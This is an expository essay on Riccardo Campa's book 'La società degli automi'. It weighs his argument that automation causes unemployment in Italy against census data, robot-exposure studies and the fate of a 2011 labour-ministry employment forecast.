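# Riccardo Campa's "La società degli automi": automation, unemployment and citizen's income in Italy

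## The book, its author and the question it asks

*La società degli automi* ("The Society of Automata", 2017) is a collection of studies on automation and jobs by Riccardo Campa, an Italian professor of sociology at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków. The studies concern technological unemployment, the loss of jobs when machines save labour faster than new uses for it appear. They also concern citizen's income (*reddito di cittadinanza*), by which Campa means an income for everyone, as a right of citizenship, that is not tied to a job. The Rome publisher D Editore published the 192-page book in a series that Campa edits. It has a preface by the politician Claudio Cominardi, an introduction and six chapters.

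According to the publisher's description, people have discussed technological unemployment for at least two centuries, and shorter working hours, the growth of public education and new sectors of the economy have so far prevented mass unemployment. Campa asks whether the latest computers and robots, which behave more and more like human beings and sometimes outperform them, are leading to a point of no return with few ways out. On this account, politics makes matters worse because under neoliberalism, the doctrine that markets should run with little state interference, governments have abandoned the idea of social and industrial policy. Such policy was largely responsible for shorter hours and public schooling. Citizen's income is one of several proposals, meant to share the gains from robots more fairly without opposing the machines themselves. The argument accepts that the earlier remedies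 worked, so it depends on whether they are now failing.

Cominardi's preface connects the book to Italian politics. A former industrial technician and programmer, Cominardi entered the Chamber of Deputies in 2013 for the Five Star Movement, which campaigned for a citizen's income. As a member of the Chamber's Labour Committee, he helped present *Lavoro 2025*, a forecasting study directed by the sociologist Domenico De Masi. *M5S/ Lavoro*, in the online newspaper Affaritaliani, reported the study's central forecast for Italy as annual growth of 1.3% in output, 0.9% in productivity and 0.4% in employment, which means a sluggish economy that still adds jobs.

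Cominardi became undersecretary at the Ministry of Labour in June 2018. The Chamber of Deputies' *Resoconto stenografico* (2019), the verbatim record of its debates, shows him defending the bill for a benefit that had the same name as Campa's proposal, Reddito di cittadinanza, but did not go to everyone. He described it as a measure for households in poverty. Elena Carnevali, of the opposition Democratic Party, said that to qualify, people would need the robots to have stolen their house as well as their job.

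Readers without the Italian book can follow its argument in several of Campa's shorter works. Two articles date from 2014: *Workers and Automata*, on Italy, and *Technological Growth and Unemployment*, on four possible futures. Two more, from 2017, deal with Marx on automation and unemployment. The English collection *Still Think Robots Can't Do Your Job?* (Campa, 2018) reprints the 2014 articles with other essays. None of these is a translation of the Italian book. In the collection's acknowledgements, Campa describes the Italian book as partly covering the same topic but "still more focused on Italian issues", and adds that it "rapidly became a bestseller in Italy", without giving sales figures. In one of the articles on Marx, *Disoccupazione tecnologica. La lezione dimenticata di Karl Marx* (2017), Campa refers readers to two sources on the history of the idea of technological unemployment: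 pages 145 to 160 of the book for Italian readers, and *Technological Unemployment. A Brief History of an Idea*, an article that a journal republished in 2018, for English readers.

### A summer job in the 1980s

Campa studied electronics before turning to social science. He founded the Italian Transhumanist Association in 2004 and later served as a director of the World Transhumanist Association, according to AbeBooks' author page *Riccardo Campa*. In *Transumanesimo e religioni*, Campa (2026) defines transhumanism as a movement for using science and technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and disease. So he supports automation even as he warns about its effect on jobs.

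In the preface to the English collection, Campa traces his interest in the subject to a factory where he worked as a teenager in the 1980s. He did manual work there in the summers to pay for his studies, as the first wave of robots was reaching Italian industry. He recalls that every week the company brought in a new machine and fired a few workers, who had little protection because they were seasonal staff. One day a computerised scale arrived in his department, plainly meant to do his team's work. At the start of the meal break, Campa went to look at it and heard the boss say that the company had not yet found anyone who could supervise it. He skipped lunch and read the instruction manual. When the bell rang, he told the boss that he studied electronics and knew how the scale worked.

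Campa, then sixteen, became the supervisor. The company dismissed the rest of the team, and some of them did not find another job for a long time. He does not blame them. If they had all skipped lunch to study the manual, the scale would still have needed only one supervisor. He later doubts education as a remedy on the same grounds, since training can determine who gets the remaining job without creating more jobs.

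Campa calls the episode "participant observation", the sociologist's term for studying a group from inside it. But it is a single memory of one department, and it covers little of what happened outside the factory. Economists rarely dispute that a machine can replace a team of workers, but they disagree about what happens next to those workers and to the money the company saves on their wages.

### From the Luddites to Keynes

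Campa begins his history of this argument by noting that the term "technological unemployment" treats technical progress as a cause of unemployment, so anyone who uses it has already accepted a theory. How controversial the theory is depends on the scale. Machines have replaced most of the workers in whole sectors. Campa cites figures for the United States in which agriculture employed 41% of the population in 1900 and 2% a century later. But the people who left farming found work in factories, and when factories cut jobs, many of their workers moved into services. Campa accepts that rising productivity has not so far produced permanent unemployment globally. He insists only that technological unemployment exists for a time, or in particular places.

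The Luddites, English workers who destroyed machinery in the first years of the nineteenth century, were the best-known people to act on the fear. The government responded with the death penalty. Following the historian David Noble, Campa argues that they did not hate technology, but broke machines because their other choices were to starve or to attack the owners, both of which were worse. Economists later named the "Luddite fallacy" after them. It is the belief that new technology permanently lowers total employment. A weaver who blames the power loom for the loss of a job does not commit this fallacy. The supposed mistake is to conclude from such losses that employment will fall across the whole economy and never recover. In his 2017 article on Marx, Campa complains that the label kept the whole subject out of "serious" economics for years.

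What economists set against the Luddite belief is compensation, meaning the processes by which an economy creates new jobs to replace those that machines remove. Marx gave the theory its name, though he did not accept it. In the classical version, as Campa summarises it, the jobs come from several places:

- Somebody has to build the machines.
- Machines lower costs and so prices, which leads people to buy more and firms to hire.
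- Owners who save on wages spend the money on other things, and the makers of those things need workers.

Any of these routes can fall short. Machine-building may employ few people, and buyers may already have enough of the cheaper product. Campa points out that the last route depends on the premise that all income gets spent.

David Ricardo, one of the founders of classical economics, first defended this theory and then withdrew his support. In the third edition of the *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, in 1821, he wrote that he still thought machinery good for landlords and capitalists, but now held that it was "often very injurious" to labourers. He argued that, under certain conditions, a machine could be profitable for its owner even while it reduced the gross produce, the total output of the economy. The fund that supports workers would then shrink, and some of them would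 become redundant. John Stuart Mill replied in 1848 that workers in the affected trade clearly could suffer for a time, but that in a rich country machinery was unlikely to reduce output or employment overall.

Economists consoled workers by telling them that their suffering was temporary and that machines took over an industry only gradually. Marx dismissed this, writing that the first consolation "cancels out the second". The two are hard to reconcile, because while a change spreads slowly, there is always a new group of workers going through the "temporary" stage.

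By the early twentieth century the orthodox answer had become more exact. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell worked it out for farming. Take B acres and A labourers. Farmers keep the old method on m acres, with x labourers per acre and an output of f(x) per acre, and adopt a new one on n acres, with y labourers and an output of g(y). Total output is m·f(x) + n·g(y), where m + n = B and m·x + n·y = A. It reaches its maximum when

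f′(x) = g′(y) and f(x) − x·f′(x) = g(y) − y·g′(y).

The first equation means that one more labourer would add the same amount under either method, so the wage is the same under both. The second means that the rent left over per acre is also the same. Labourers displaced by the new method move to land still farmed by the old method, where each additional worker adds less, and the wage falls until farmers are willing to employ them all. Wicksell concluded that lasting unemployment comes from wages that cannot fall, not from machines.

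The condition m·x + n·y = A assumes that every labourer is employed. The calculation therefore finds the wage at which employers would hire everyone, but it does not show that wages will fall that far, or that a family could live on them if they did. Campa stresses the latter point. He argues that in an unregulated capitalist economy, the result is technological unemployment if the government protects a minimum wage, and "technological impoverishment" if it lets wages fall. He calls this the "technological paradox" because it arises just when machines could make everyone better off. An unemployment rate would not capture this impoverishment, so it is an incomplete test of his argument.

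The slump after the crash of 1929 revived the subject. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes described technological unemployment as "a new disease", but in the same passage called it only "a temporary phase of maladjustment". He expected people eventually to work about fifteen hours a week. Campa reads this as a forecast for the next few decades, although Keynes's essay, *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, looks a hundred years ahead. The American economist Paul Douglas argued in the same year that industry would reabsorb displaced workers automatically, because lower costs would raise demand. Alvin Hansen replied in 1931 that Douglas was reviving the doctrine that Ricardo had abandoned. In 1942 Hans Neisser cited continuing mass unemployment as proof against the orthodox view. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a collapse in spending puts people out of work whether or not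 anyone has installed new machines.

### The disagreement that remains

Most economists still expect displaced workers to find other work in time. Campa names David Autor as a current defender of that view. In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, Autor (2015) draws on strong historical evidence. The share of the American population in work rose during the twentieth century, even as women moved from the home into paid employment, and unemployment went up and down with no apparent long-run increase. If machines had steadily destroyed more jobs than they created, the economy could hardly have absorbed so many new workers.

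Campa disputes who deserves credit for the record more than the record itself. Entrepreneurs created new industries, he writes, but unions and socialist parties also roughly halved working hours from their nineteenth-century level and won pensions and paid leave, which obliged employers to hire more people than they otherwise would have. He also credits emigration, military spending and public jobs that nobody really needed, a "permanent masked dole". He does not estimate how many jobs each of these accounts for, so the list doesn't show what markets would have done alone. His point about hours is harder to dismiss, because Autor's ratio counts people with jobs rather than the hours they work, and it can rise while each person works much less.

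In 1976 the economist and sociologist Adolph Lowe, whom Campa quotes, granted that labour-saving innovations usually cause unemployment at first, and that new jobs can replace the lost ones given enough time. He doubted whether a free market has any mechanism that reliably does this quickly, before the initial losses do further damage. Neither two centuries of eventual recovery nor the example of a factory that replaced a team with a scale settles that question. In *Technological Growth and Unemployment*, Campa grants that the link between technology and structural unemployment, the kind that outlasts a recession, is still hypothetical. To show that the link is real, he needs a country where machines have removed jobs and new ones have failed to follow, and he looks first in Italy.

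## How Campa links automation to the loss of Italian factory jobs

In *Workers and Automata*, Campa (2014) notes that Italy had the highest youth unemployment in the G7 group of rich countries. It also ranked second in Europe and fourth in the world for robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 people employed in industry. Campa concludes that automation is at least "a contributory cause" of unemployment.

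Campa writes that most economists blamed Italian unemployment on inflexible labour laws and high labour costs. He replies that governments had been loosening those laws since the early 1990s, yet growth over the decade to 2013 was −0.1%. He also cites figures from a 1998 book by Luciano Gallino, a leading Italian sociologist of work. Denmark spent 32.7% of national product on welfare and had the lowest unemployment in Europe, while Spain spent less than Italy and had a rate above 22%. These comparisons cast doubt on the usual explanation, but they are not evidence that machines caused the unemployment.

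Germany had more robots than Italy and, if Italy was the worst in the G7, less youth unemployment, so the two rankings do not point to robots as the cause either. Germany's lead in robots has since grown. Italy had 219 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2022, against a world average of 151, according to *Automation and young workers' job trajectories* (Battisti, Brunetti and colleagues, 2024). *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* (International Federation of Robotics, 2026) gives figures for 2024, which place Italy in the world's top twenty but outside the top ten. Germany is third with 449, and Switzerland is tenth with 294.

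### Fewer workers, more goods

Campa's main evidence comes from the industrial censuses of Istat, Italy's national statistics institute. Manufacturing employment rose from about 3.5 million in 1951 to 5.8 million in 1981, then fell to 5.2 million in 1991 and 3,891,983 at the end of 2011 (Istat 2014). Between 1981 and 2001, total employment and industrial output both grew, even though factories employed fewer people. Factories were also installing computers and robots during those years, and Campa infers that automation contributed to the loss of manufacturing jobs.

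Campa documents employment much better than automation in this comparison. He defines an automaton so broadly that dishwashers and power looms qualify, but he counts only industrial robots. He cites a United Nations figure of more than 50,000 robots in Italy in the early 2000s, and a 2007 newspaper report that a robot cost a quarter of its 1990 price. He has no decade-by-decade robot numbers to compare with the censuses.

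Campa's factory example is Robogate, a welding system that Fiat installed in 1978. He takes the details from a 1980 *New Scientist* report. A low platform carried the parts of a car body past a series of cells, each with two to four robots. A central computer controlled the platform's movement through wires under the floor. To change models, engineers rewrote the software and fitted gates for the new body shape. Two people could run the plant, compared with 100 at a plant where workers welded by hand.

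This is a 98% reduction in labour for one operation. How many jobs the car industry lost as a result depends on how many more cars it went on to sell, which is the subject of Gallino's argument.

### Gallino's equation

Gallino, whom Campa quotes at length, observed that a firm can use new technology to produce more with the same workers or to produce the same amount with fewer. The outcome depends on the market. If a firm sells Q units a year and each worker makes p units a year, it needs L = Q/p workers, so employment falls whenever p grows faster than Q.

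Suppose a factory has 1,000 workers who each make 100 washing machines a year, and new equipment raises this to 130.

| Change in sales | Machines sold | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| +30% | 130,000 | 1,000 |
| +10% | 110,000 | 846 |
| none | 100,000 | 769 |

Even with sales up by 10%, the factory has 154 fewer jobs. Campa finds the same pattern of higher output and fewer jobs in Italy. Gallino argued that markets cannot expand forever, and that Italian companies sold mature products with partly static demand and exports that were hard to increase. According to a review of his book that Campa reproduces, Italy's national product had doubled in thirty years, while the number of workers had risen by only 2.1%, or 400,000.

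The equation is simple arithmetic and holds for any factory. People can dispute the claim about markets and whether a result for one industry applies to a whole economy. An equation for the washing-machine industry leaves out new jobs in other industries, such as restaurants, that could offset the losses.

### Machines that make machines

Gallino answered part of this objection with the idea of "recursive automation." In the past, he said, some people who lost their jobs to machines found work making the machines. When firms automate that work too, machines produce other machines, and the industry that causes the job losses can no longer make up for them.

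Campa looks for this effect in the 2011 census. He finds that computer and electronics manufacturing gained firms but lost workers between 2001 and 2011, while computer repair lost both. Only machinery manufacturing gained both, adding 6,150 workers. He compares this gain with a loss of about a million manufacturing jobs. Istat's figure for the loss is 919,000, which makes the gain 0.7% of it.

That is a strong argument against the idea that factory workers can simply move into building the machines. But it doesn't establish recursive automation, because Campa offers another explanation for the small number. Gallino pointed out that a country that buys its technology from abroad loses jobs as its productivity rises, without gaining the jobs of making that technology. Campa says that Italy lost its position in digital electronics, particularly after the computer maker Olivetti collapsed in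 1997, and that it has no manufacturers of computers or mobile phones. Italy spent 1.13% of national product on research in 2006, while the European Union spent 1.85% in 2007.

If machines build the machines, the replacement jobs do not exist anywhere, so industrial policy cannot bring them to Italy. If Italy imports the machines, the jobs exist in the countries that make them, and Italy could gain some by investing in its own industry. This was possible, since Robogate was an Italian invention and Fiat had sold a system to Chrysler by 1980. The figure of 6,150 is consistent with either explanation.

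### What the censuses cannot separate

Campa accepts that correlation does not prove causation and treats the statistics as a starting point. "If statistics do not give certainty, imagine mere impressions," he writes. The full results for 2001 to 2011 support his argument less than the manufacturing figures alone do. The table shows the change in the number of workers in businesses, public bodies and non-profit organisations, from Istat's *9° Censimento dell’industria e dei servizi e Censimento delle istituzioni non profit* (2013).

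| Sector | Change, 2001–2011 |
|---|---|
| Industry and construction (manufacturing alone: about −919,000) | −874,833 |
| Trade, hotels and restaurants | +721,794 |
| Business services | +612,390 |
| Health and social care | +206,148 |
| Public administration | −143,355 |
| All sectors, including those not listed | +535,186 |

Manufacturing lost about 19% of its workers, but total employment rose by 2.8%. New jobs can offset those lost to machines in sectors such as trade and services, where employment grew, as well as in machine-building. The censuses count people, so they cannot show whether the new jobs had comparable hours or pay, or whether automation created them.

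Some of the growth in services may not be new work. When a factory outsources its cleaning or payroll, the statistics count the same person doing the same job under business services instead of manufacturing. The table does not show how often this happened.

Foreign competition is another possible cause of the losses. Istat lists textiles, clothing and footwear among the branches with the steepest falls in employment, along with tobacco, coke production and the repair of machinery. Dottori (2020), in the Bank of Italy study *Robots and employment*, observed that textile firms used hardly any robots. Other machinery may have eliminated jobs there, but so may imports and the relocation of factories to cheaper countries. Campa himself says low-tech firms will always find it worthwhile to relocate.

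Weak demand is another possible cause of the job losses. According to Istat's *Check–Up delle imprese italiane* (2013), the Italian economy grew by only 1.6% in real terms between 2001 and 2012, the slowest growth in Europe. Gallino's equation allows for slow sales, but a firm that dismisses workers because it has too few orders would do so without any new machine. Employment rose by 2.8% over roughly the same period, so output per worker can hardly have grown in the economy as a whole. Machines reduce the number of workers an economy needs only if output per worker grows, although productivity in manufacturing alone may have risen faster.

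The timing also fits Campa's argument poorly. Employment in Italian businesses grew steadily until 2008 and began to fall in 2009. Dottori found that Italy's stock of robots, which had been growing about as fast as Germany's, levelled off around the time of the financial crisis. Campa acknowledges that the years after 2001 are "less linear", since output fell along with employment in the crisis. His case is therefore stronger for the 1980s and 1990s.

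### Robots in 784 local labour markets

Research on those earlier decades, which Campa does not cite, gives his argument some support. *The Empirics of Technology, Employment and Occupations* (Montobbio, Staccioli and colleagues, 2022) reviews two studies from the 1990s by Marco Vivarelli, one of its co-authors. Using data for 1960 to 1988, Vivarelli found that compensation in Italy was too weak to offset the jobs lost to labour-saving methods. The American economy did better because it introduced more new products. Vivarelli and colleagues also found that productivity growth in Italian manufacturing was associated with lower employment. Montobbio and colleagues warn, however, that studies of whole economies are hard to interpret, because technology is difficult to measure at that scale and many mechanisms operate at once.

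Dottori approached the problem by comparing places. He divided Italy into 784 local labour markets, areas within which people commute to work, and followed employment in each from 1991 to 2016. Nobody had counted robots town by town, so he estimated each area's exposure from its industries:

exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs in 1991) × (robots added nationally in that industry per 1,000 workers)

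An area's exposure would be 10 if a fifth of its jobs were in an industry that added 50 robots per 1,000 workers and its other industries added none. The question is whether employment grew more slowly in areas with higher exposure.

Firms tend to buy robots when orders are strong, which is also when they hire, so a simple comparison of robot use and employment could mislead. Dottori therefore used the growth of robots in the same industries in eight other European countries as an instrument, a substitute measure that should affect Italian employment only through robot use in Italy. Cheaper and better welding robots reach car plants everywhere, but a surge in orders at one Italian factory should not affect robot purchases in Denmark. He also controlled for trade with China and Eastern Europe, investment in computers and communications equipment, and each area's initial share of manufacturing.

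He found no statistically significant effect on total employment. The estimate for manufacturing was negative, but only weakly significant or not significant once he controlled for trade and computers. Taken at face value, the estimate would mean that robots accounted for about 17% of the decline in manufacturing employment over 25 years. That is compatible with robots being "a contributory cause" of the loss of factory jobs, but not of unemployment across the economy.

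This result leaves part of Campa's claim untested. Dottori measured the effect of industrial robots, but Campa also counts computers as automation, and the study includes them only as a control. Because the study compares areas with each other, it would also miss job losses that affected every area equally.

### Who adjusted

Campa's story of the computerised scale suggests that a new machine harms existing workers. To check this, Dottori followed people aged 22 to 41 who were working in manufacturing in 1993. Over the next 23 years, those in industries with high exposure to robots (the 75th percentile) worked 93 days more in total than those in industries with low exposure (the 25th percentile), or about four days a year. The whole gain came from staying longer with the original employer. People who moved to another firm in the same industry, or left manufacturing altogether, worked somewhat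 less than people who made the same move from industries with fewer robots.

The larger change was in hiring. Manufacturing's share of new entrants to employment fell from 24.1% in 1993 to 16.2% in 2016, and Dottori attributes about a fifth of this fall to robots. Factories kept the workers they had and recruited fewer young people. This is the closest the later research comes to Campa's opening point about youth unemployment. But Dottori's figures cover only people who found a job, so they can show newcomers going into other industries but not into unemployment.

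Campa also argues that machines can impoverish workers without making them unemployed. Dottori found no significant effect on average wages, but managers and white-collar staff gained more than manual workers, and the youngest workers did worse on pay, especially after leaving their original firm. Weak evidence also suggests lower wages among those who had earned least at the start. These effects are modest, but their direction is consistent with Campa's argument.

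An average effect of zero can hide gains in some occupations and losses in others. Caselli, Fracasso and colleagues (2024), in *What workers and robots do*, looked for such changes between 2011 and 2018. They matched 123 occupations to 13 types of robot, pairing welders with welding robots, for example, and used robot growth in Japan, South Korea and the United States as their instrument. Where robot adoption grew by one percentage point more, the share of working-age people employed as robot operators, including those who install and maintain the machines, rose by 0.321 points more. The share working as porters or in other jobs that rely heavily on torso strength fell by 0.834 points more. They found no effect on overall employment or unemployment.

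So the machines did bring new jobs, and more than Campa's account would suggest. But the study counts the jobs in each occupation and does not follow individuals, so it cannot show whether any porter became an operator. The result for physically demanding jobs is also less secure than the one for operators, because it lost statistical significance when Caselli and colleagues based the instrument on all countries outside Europe.

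Battisti and colleagues, writing for the public policy institute INAPP, did follow individuals: 67,709 workers aged 15 to 30, from 2018 to mid-2023. That period includes the pandemic and the government's temporary ban on layoffs. Some of the workers had taken jobs at firms that had invested between 2015 and 2017 in robots, big data, internet-connected devices or augmented reality. These workers were about 8% to 10% more likely to be employed in later quarters, even if they had since left the firm.

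Their experience is nearly the opposite of what happened to Campa's colleagues at the factory, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of automation. Firms that can afford new technology may already be healthier and may choose more employable recruits. Battisti and colleagues controlled for many characteristics of firms and workers, and the association remained when they accounted for other kinds of investment. But they observed only young people who had found work, not those whom an automated firm never hired. Automation may also reduce employment at rival firms. Dottori cites research on France and Spain in which companies that adopted robots added workers while their competitors cut jobs.

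Dottori is also cautious about applying the Italian results to the future. Robot adoption slowed considerably after the financial crisis, but he warns that it could speed up again as robots become cheaper and more flexible, and that its effects may not be proportional to those of the past.

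## What Campa forecasts for jobs, and how the forecasts have fared

Campa credits shorter working hours, education and new jobs in services with preventing mass unemployment so far. He bases his forecasts on the argument that all three are becoming less effective. He also uses this argument to answer a common objection, made by the economist Alex Tabarrok in 2003, that if new technology destroyed jobs, two centuries of rising productivity would have put everyone out of work. Campa replies that a good record is a reason for optimism but not a guarantee, because conditions can change.

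### Why the old remedies may stop working

In *Workers and Automata*, Campa quotes Gallino's estimate that people worked about 3,000 hours a year at the start of the twentieth century, 2,500 in the middle and 1,600 to 1,700 by the end. At the end-of-century figure, it takes about 1.8 times as many people to work the same total hours as it did at the start.

Campa thinks globalisation prevents any country from cutting working hours alone while keeping pay the same. If Italy did so, its companies would face higher costs than their foreign competitors and could move production abroad. Campa calls such a policy "suicidal" unless every country adopts it, and there is no world government to make them do so. If pay fell along with hours, an hour of labour would cost no more than before, but workers would earn less.

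Campa nevertheless ends the article by recommending shorter hours. *Technological Growth and Unemployment* explains how he reconciles the two positions. A company's threat to leave is serious only if it employs many people, so a company that runs almost entirely on machines has little to threaten with. At that stage, Campa argues, a technologically advanced country could partly close its economy and cut hours safely. If so, shorter hours are hardest to introduce during the transition, when companies still employ enough people to make the threat serious.

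A more basic problem with education, in Campa's view, is that retraining takes months or years and may fail. He quotes Jeremy Rifkin, the author of *The End of Work* (1995), who thought it naive to expect large numbers of displaced workers to become physicists, computer scientists or lawyers. In *Automation, Education, Unemployment*, Campa (2017) also doubts that such professions are safe from automation.

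Campa criticises *Disruptive Technologies*, a 2013 report by the McKinsey Global Institute. McKinsey's analysts recommended more training in mathematics, science and engineering for workers whom robots might displace. They also expected computers to take on "knowledge work", meaning tasks that need complex analysis, subtle judgement and creative problem-solving. They estimated that by 2025 this could add as much output as 75 to 90 million full-time workers in advanced economies and 35 to 50 million in developing countries. Campa objects that universities train people for this same work, so more graduates would compete for jobs that software was taking over. He adds that workers are also customers, so companies that cut their wage bills could find it harder to sell what they make.

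An increase in output equal to the work of 75 million people does not necessarily mean 75 million lost jobs, because the effect on employment depends, as in Gallino's equation, on how much more companies can sell. Campa acknowledges that McKinsey gave a mixed answer on whether knowledge workers would lose their jobs or become more productive.

Italian figures from before the recent advances in AI show that education still protected individuals from unemployment. In 2020 the unemployment rate was 5.3% for graduates and 16.2% for people with no more than primary schooling, according to Istat's *Mercato del lavoro*, the labour chapter of its 2021 yearbook. This is consistent with Campa's view, since he doubts only that training increases the number of jobs.

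In Campa's argument, services are the last sector where displaced workers could find jobs. He cites a 2007 newspaper article in which the roboticist Bruno Siciliano described robots imitating master potters in southern Italy. An optical system recorded a craftsman's irregular brushstrokes, and engineers used the recordings to program a robot that painted tiles, no two of them alike. Campa reasons that if a machine can reproduce even human imprecision, there are few services machines cannot perform. The example shows that the task was technically possible, but not that using the robot cost less than employing the potter.

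By 2017 Campa's forecasts were less sweeping. He wrote that audiences pay to watch a human drummer even though a drum machine keeps better time, and that people with psychological problems need relationships with other people. He expected an automated society to need more social workers than the present one. That leaves some service jobs for people, provided that somebody has the money to pay for them.

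### Four possible futures

*Technological Growth and Unemployment* is a scenario analysis. It describes several possible futures and what would cause each, rather than predicting one. Campa criticises forecasters, especially engineers, who treat technology as the cause of everything and ignore what governments do. He distinguishes futures in which human work disappears from futures in which robots disappear, and asks in each case whether the ruling class intended the result.

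| Scenario | Technology | Political and economic system | Industrial policy | Distribution of wealth | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned end of work | Grows | Unchanged | None: growth is spontaneous | By the market | A few owners prosper, and most people are poor or jobless |
| Planned end of robots | Declines | Radically changed | Planned decline | Social redistribution | A poor, closed economy, vulnerable to stronger rivals |
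| Unplanned end of robots | Declines | Unchanged | None: decline is spontaneous | By the market or social redistribution | Deindustrialisation |
| Planned end of work | Grows | Radically changed | Planned growth | Social redistribution | Machines do most of the work, and everyone has an income |

The scenario of an unplanned end of work comes from Hans Moravec, a robotics engineer whom Campa describes as a supporter of capitalism. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), Moravec predicted four generations of robots, one for each of the first four decades of the twenty-first century. The first would be the kind shown at exhibitions. The second would replace people in various tasks outside manufacturing, the third would compete with them in every sector, and the fourth would be superhuman. Moravec thought shorter hours could not offset the job losses, because the working day would have to fall to "practically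 zero" for everyone to have a job.

Moravec also explained why services would not absorb displaced workers. Service workers depend on customers, many of whom work in the industries that produce essential goods. When robots take those customers' jobs, businesses such as restaurants and concert halls lose their spending. Money accumulates with the owners of the industries and becomes scarce among service workers. In what Moravec called the "ridiculous extreme", robots fill warehouses with goods that nobody can afford. Campa compares a less extreme outcome to the Middle Ages, with shareholders in place of landowners.

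A country could try to avoid this by banning intelligent machines, but Campa thinks its goods would then be too expensive to compete, so it would have to close its borders to imports. Smugglers would then bring in advanced products, and better-armed countries could overpower it. Only a worldwide ban would remove the danger, and to enforce it, a global government would also have to destroy the scientific knowledge behind the machines. Campa says this idea is more like science fiction than anything technology enthusiasts propose.

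Robots could also disappear without anyone wanting it. Campa believed that austerity, the policy of cutting public spending during a slump, was already deindustrialising Italy. He also describes how generous policies could have the same result. Voters tax automated companies so heavily that the companies fail, and the whole population loses the income that those taxes paid for.

Campa prefers the last scenario, the planned end of work. It also draws on Moravec, who discussed giving every citizen shares in automated industries. Some people would still work, because Campa expects that people will have to supervise the machines. He defines radical change as requiring the state to control the central bank and citizens to own the robotised industries. But in the conclusion he accepts a version that this definition would exclude, in which taxes pay for everyone's income.

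Campa gives no percentage of jobs lost in any scenario, and the only dates are Moravec's. He expects a mixture of the good and bad outcomes, depending on each country's political awareness, infrastructure and degree of democracy. In the 2017 article, he instead calls the planned end of work the most plausible scenario, because Finland and other countries were considering an unconditional income. The earlier forecast is more cautious but hard to test, since almost any combination of national results would fit it. The scenarios are more useful for identifying the decisions that would lead to each future than for judging how likely each one is.

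### How many Italian jobs could machines do?

In *The probability of automation of occupations in Italy*, Filippi and Trento (2019) used two methods to calculate the share of Italian workers at high risk of being replaced by automation. One method gave 33.2% and the other 18.1%.

The higher figure uses a method that Carl Frey and Michael Osborne developed for the United States. With the help of technology experts, they labelled 70 of 702 occupations as automatable or not. They then used a statistical model to estimate the probability of automation for the rest, based on nine measures of how much the work depends on perception and manipulation, creativity, or social skills. They counted a probability above 0.7 as high risk, and 47% of American workers were in that category. The lower Italian figure comes from a method that examines the tasks within each job. An occupation that looks automatable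 as a whole usually includes some tasks that are hard for machines, so this method puts fewer workers in the high-risk category.

The choice of method almost halves the estimate. Both figures concern what machines could technically do, so neither is a forecast of unemployment. Filippi and Trento point out that actual automation may be lower, since it also depends on whether it is profitable, and that technology creates jobs too. They consider education and training the most effective policy, while Campa trusts that remedy least.

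Frey and Osborne's estimates may also understate how exposed office and professional work is to automation. Their experts classed accountants as automatable and lawyers and doctors as safe. They assumed that creative and social tasks would remain hard to automate for about twenty years, but AI systems can now write, program and hold conversations.

### The labour ministry's projection for 2020

Campa took a position on one forecast for a specific year. In February 2011 the Italian labour ministry projected that between 23.257 and 24.902 million people would have jobs in 2020. It expected the supply of workers to shrink, and concluded that Italy would need about 100,000 immigrant workers a year until 2015 and 260,000 a year from 2016 to 2020, or 1.8 million in all.

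Campa considered this badly wrong because, he wrote, the ministry had ignored the economic crisis and had derived employment from expected production without allowing for automation to raise productivity. If robots replaced nurses and bricklayers, the immigrants would have neither work nor the rights of citizens. He warned of "six million immigrant workers", which he reached by adding the 1.8 million to the four million foreigners already in Italy. But the four million included residents of all ages, even children, so his total is too high.

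The table compares the projection with what happened. The figures for employment and the labour force come from Istat's 2021 yearbook.

| | Ministry's projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People employed, 2020 | 23.257 to 24.902 million | 22.904 million |
| Labour force (employed and unemployed), 2020 | 23.0 to 23.593 million | 25.214 million |
| Immigration | 1.8 million more workers needed, 2011–2020 | About 0.8 million more foreign residents, January 2010 to January 2021 |

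Employment was 353,000 below even the lowest projection. The gap is wider in a later series based on new European definitions. Istat's *Mercato del lavoro*, in the next edition of the yearbook, gives 22.554 million people employed in 2021, 169,000 more than the year before, which implies about 22.385 million in 2020.

Campa was right that the ministry was too optimistic, but the pandemic explains most of the shortfall. Italy lost 456,000 jobs in 2020. About 23.36 million people had been employed in 2019, slightly more than the bottom of the ministry's projected range. Nearly all the lost jobs were in services, while employment in industry barely changed. Automation is unlikely to cause such a sudden drop. Even before the pandemic, employment was too low to reach the upper half of the range, and of Campa's two reasons, the economic crisis explains this more convincingly.

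The ministry also expected the labour force to shrink by 5.5% to 7.9% from 24.97 million, but it grew slightly. The comparison is not exact, because the actual figure includes immigrants who arrived during the decade. The ministry seems to have left them out of its forecast to calculate how many Italy would need.

Immigration is harder to measure. Campa gives 4.235 million foreign residents for January 2010, and *Gli stranieri nel mercato del lavoro in Italia* (2021), a report by the ministry's immigration department, counted 5.036 million in January 2021. The difference understates immigration, because more than 1.3 million people became Italian citizens after 2010 and dropped out of the count, according to Fondazione Leone Moressa's *Rapporto 2021 sull'economia dell'immigrazione* (2021). The foundation also found that Italy issued 106,000 residence permits in 2020, fewer than a tenth of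 them for work, down from 600,000 in 2010. Even allowing for the pandemic and for EU citizens, who need no permit, this is far below 260,000 new workers a year.

Campa's concern about immigrants' insecurity had some basis. Welforum.it's *XI Rapporto sull'Economia delle Migrazioni* (2021) reports that the number of foreigners in work fell by 6.4% in 2020, compared with 1.4% for Italians. Robots did not cause this drop; foreigners were concentrated in temporary and seasonal jobs.

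### Italian employment in 2026

Employment has since recovered. Italy had 24.314 million people in work in October 2026, according to the Istat release reproduced by imgpress in *Istat* (2026). That is well within the range the ministry had projected for 2020, though six years late. The unemployment rate was 6.5%. In 2014 Campa wrote that a rate of 10% to 12% was already causing social tension and crime, and that a much higher one was possible.

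Recent figures show no sign of a shift to shorter hours, which a count of people in work might not reveal. In 2025 the number of employee jobs in Italian companies grew by 1.7% and total hours worked by 2.1%, according to Istat's *Mercato del lavoro IV trim 2025* (2026).

Unemployment has nevertheless risen quickly. The October rate was one and a half percentage points above Istat's first estimate for May 2026, which was 5.0% (*Employment and unemployment*, 2026). Most of the increase seems to come from people starting to look for work. Over the year to October, the number of jobseekers rose by 207,000 and employment by 152,000, while the number of people aged 15 to 64 neither working nor looking for work fell by 400,000.

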